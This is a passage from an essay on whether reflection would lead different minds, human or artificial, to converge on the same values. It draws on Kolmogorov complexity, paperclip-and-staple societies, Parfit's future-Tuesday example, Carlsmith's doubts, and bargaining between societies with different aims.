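where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of a short instruction to keep applying the method until nothing changes. Without new experience, X drops out, and E must follow from S and M alone. Chance counts as new input. When the simulated person in Beisbart and colleagues' model had to choose at random between two theories, the choice added one bit, and that bit determined whether they finished with principle P or principle Q.

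A low Kolmogorov complexity does not limit how much a mind can learn by reflection. Euclid's proof about primes followed from what people already knew about numbers, but they still had to discover it. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical 400-bit program that produces a whole civilization of brilliant mathematicians. One human brain has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than that civilization, though the civilization would know far more mathematics.

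Reflection can also discard information. In the median structure that Freivogel examined, 870 starting points led to only 22 full equilibria, so specifying a starting point takes almost 10 bits, while specifying an equilibrium takes about 4.5. The convergent morality thesis requires a similar loss of information on a much larger scale. Minds with very different values can reach the same view only if their method or later experience removes the differences, and what remains must come from something they share. Facts and logic are natural candidates, but they do not include a final aim. Universal reasoners can work out the consequences of any aim, so that ability does not give them a reason to choose the same one.

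New knowledge could reduce some of the disagreement, because people may have to restate their values when they learn that they were thinking about the world in the wrong terms. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extreme results. Values that began far apart may turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing. But very similar values may end up far apart, because small differences determine how people restate them. For example, two people who care about survival might learn that a machine can copy a person's memories into a new body. One might decide that survival means keeping the same memories, and the other that it means keeping the same body. Neither had any reason to notice this difference before they heard of the machine.

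### Paperclips and staples

Minds can agree about many rules but not about what the rules are for. Consider two imaginary societies, one whose members ultimately value only paperclips and one whose members ultimately value only staples. Both would probably forbid theft, because people who constantly have to guard their wire have less time to make things with it. Both would also learn to send steel where it is most useful. A visitor who saw only their laws might conclude that they had discovered the same morality.

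But neither society has a reason to give up its final aim. If the first learned that it could steal the second's steel without risk, its rule against theft would no longer help it make paperclips. By its own standards it should then make an exception, and reflection would help it see this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that present moral agreement is largely instrumental, meaning that people agree about what is useful for their various aims. They think most people are unlikely to both learn what is good and be motivated to pursue it.

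The defender of the convergent morality thesis doubts that human values are like the two societies' aims, because human values seem to have outgrown the purpose of producing more humans. But most people never held that purpose. Natural selection favored people who had many children, and it worked partly through other desires, such as those for company and comfort. People who use contraception are usually acting on what they want, not giving up a final aim after reflection, whereas the paperclip society would have to give up the only thing it wants.

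A mind that valued paperclips only because it believed they were good could correct that aim without acting against its deepest motive. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who wants to do a particular act because she believes it is best, and would do something else if she learned that it was better. But a mind like Alice's still has to discover what is best, so two such minds would not necessarily agree.

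### Coherent eccentrics

The paperclip society can be consistent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who is also consistent but much more like us. He cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit used the example to argue that some preferences are irrational even if the person who holds them is not mistaken about the facts.

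In 2009, Street drew a different lesson from such characters, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks that what matters for them depends on the attitudes they happen to have. Another example is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's invented Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer. If reflection only made his beliefs accurate and his preferences consistent, it would not reform him, because he could still want others to suffer.

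A man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays might not give up this preference, even though it makes his life difficult. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for Tuesday. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. That gives the Tuesday self a reason to wish the others were different, but the others do not care what happens on Tuesday.

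Natural selection would probably remove a creature that ignored injuries on Tuesdays, because it would die sooner. Such creatures show that coherence alone does not lead every mind to the same values, but they may be rare among minds that evolved. The convergent morality thesis requires only that the fraction of minds that agree is not tiny. The thesis is hard to assess because that fraction depends on which minds one counts. Evolved social animals might be a large share of the minds that exist but a negligible share of those that someone could design.

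### Doubts about agreement among humans

Carlsmith doubts we can assume that even humans would agree after reflection. Yudkowsky argues that artificial minds might reflect their way to values unlike ours because failed predictions correct a mind's beliefs but not its final aims. He writes that there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" for values, meaning that reflection can settle on more than one coherent set. Carlsmith asks why this should be true of artificial minds and not of people, who also start with conflicting motives and resolve them in different ways.

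Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the endless repetition or pleasant illusions that Yudkowsky considers worthless. More reflection might change their minds or Yudkowsky's, but Carlsmith says nobody has given good reasons to expect either.

He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups tend to think in similar ways, and both support giving painkillers to the sick. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might prefer a universe with no one in it. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate toward the ends. Agreement about familiar cases is therefore weak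 evidence of agreement about unfamiliar ones.

Partiality can also bring minds into conflict even when their values have the same form. If Bob and Sally each care most about themselves, they could agree that everyone should put themselves first and still fight over the last seat in a lifeboat.

Carlsmith's examples mostly come from people who are still reflecting, so they do not show where those people would end up. He mentions that people might learn to avoid conclusions that depend on accidents along the way, but he regards this as another convenient assumption. He also does not think disagreement would always be disastrous. Two people can end up with different values and still find each other's ideal worlds good places to live, and he expects many people's ideal futures to be far better, by his own standards, than a universe of paperclips.

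### Agreement and compromise

People who disagree can also share a world by making a deal. Suppose the paperclip and staple societies claim the same 100 tonnes of steel. A war would destroy 40 tonnes, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting would get each side 30 tonnes on average. If they divide the steel equally, each gets 50. Both should prefer the division, even though each considers the other's half wasted.

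If the paperclip society became so strong that it was certain to win and would lose only 10 tonnes in the war, it could expect 90 tonnes from fighting. It would then no longer have a reason to keep the deal, unless it had bound itself to do so. If the staple society had come to value paperclips too, the change in power would not matter, because the two would have nothing to fight about. Carlsmith thinks people live together peacefully partly because they share some values, but also because no one is strong enough to impose their own.

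The defender of the convergent morality thesis suggested that minds might reach a common aim by bargaining, even with minds they never meet. In this kind of bargain, known as acausal trade, each side works out what the other would do in return and acts accordingly. A critic objected that minds with the same values would have nothing to trade, so a bargain would show that their values had not converged. The defender answered that the line between bargaining and convergence may not be sharp, because minds that know what others want might take this into account when they reflect on their own values.

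That could happen, as it sometimes does when former enemies grow to like each other's customs. But the terms of the original bargain would depend on power. If the paperclip society had a 90 percent chance of winning the first war, it could expect 54 tonnes from fighting and would refuse an equal division. A moral realist has no reason to think that the correct values depend on military strength, so such a bargain is poor evidence of what those values are. An idealizing subjectivist can still value the bargain because it gives each side more of what is valuable by its own standards than fighting would.
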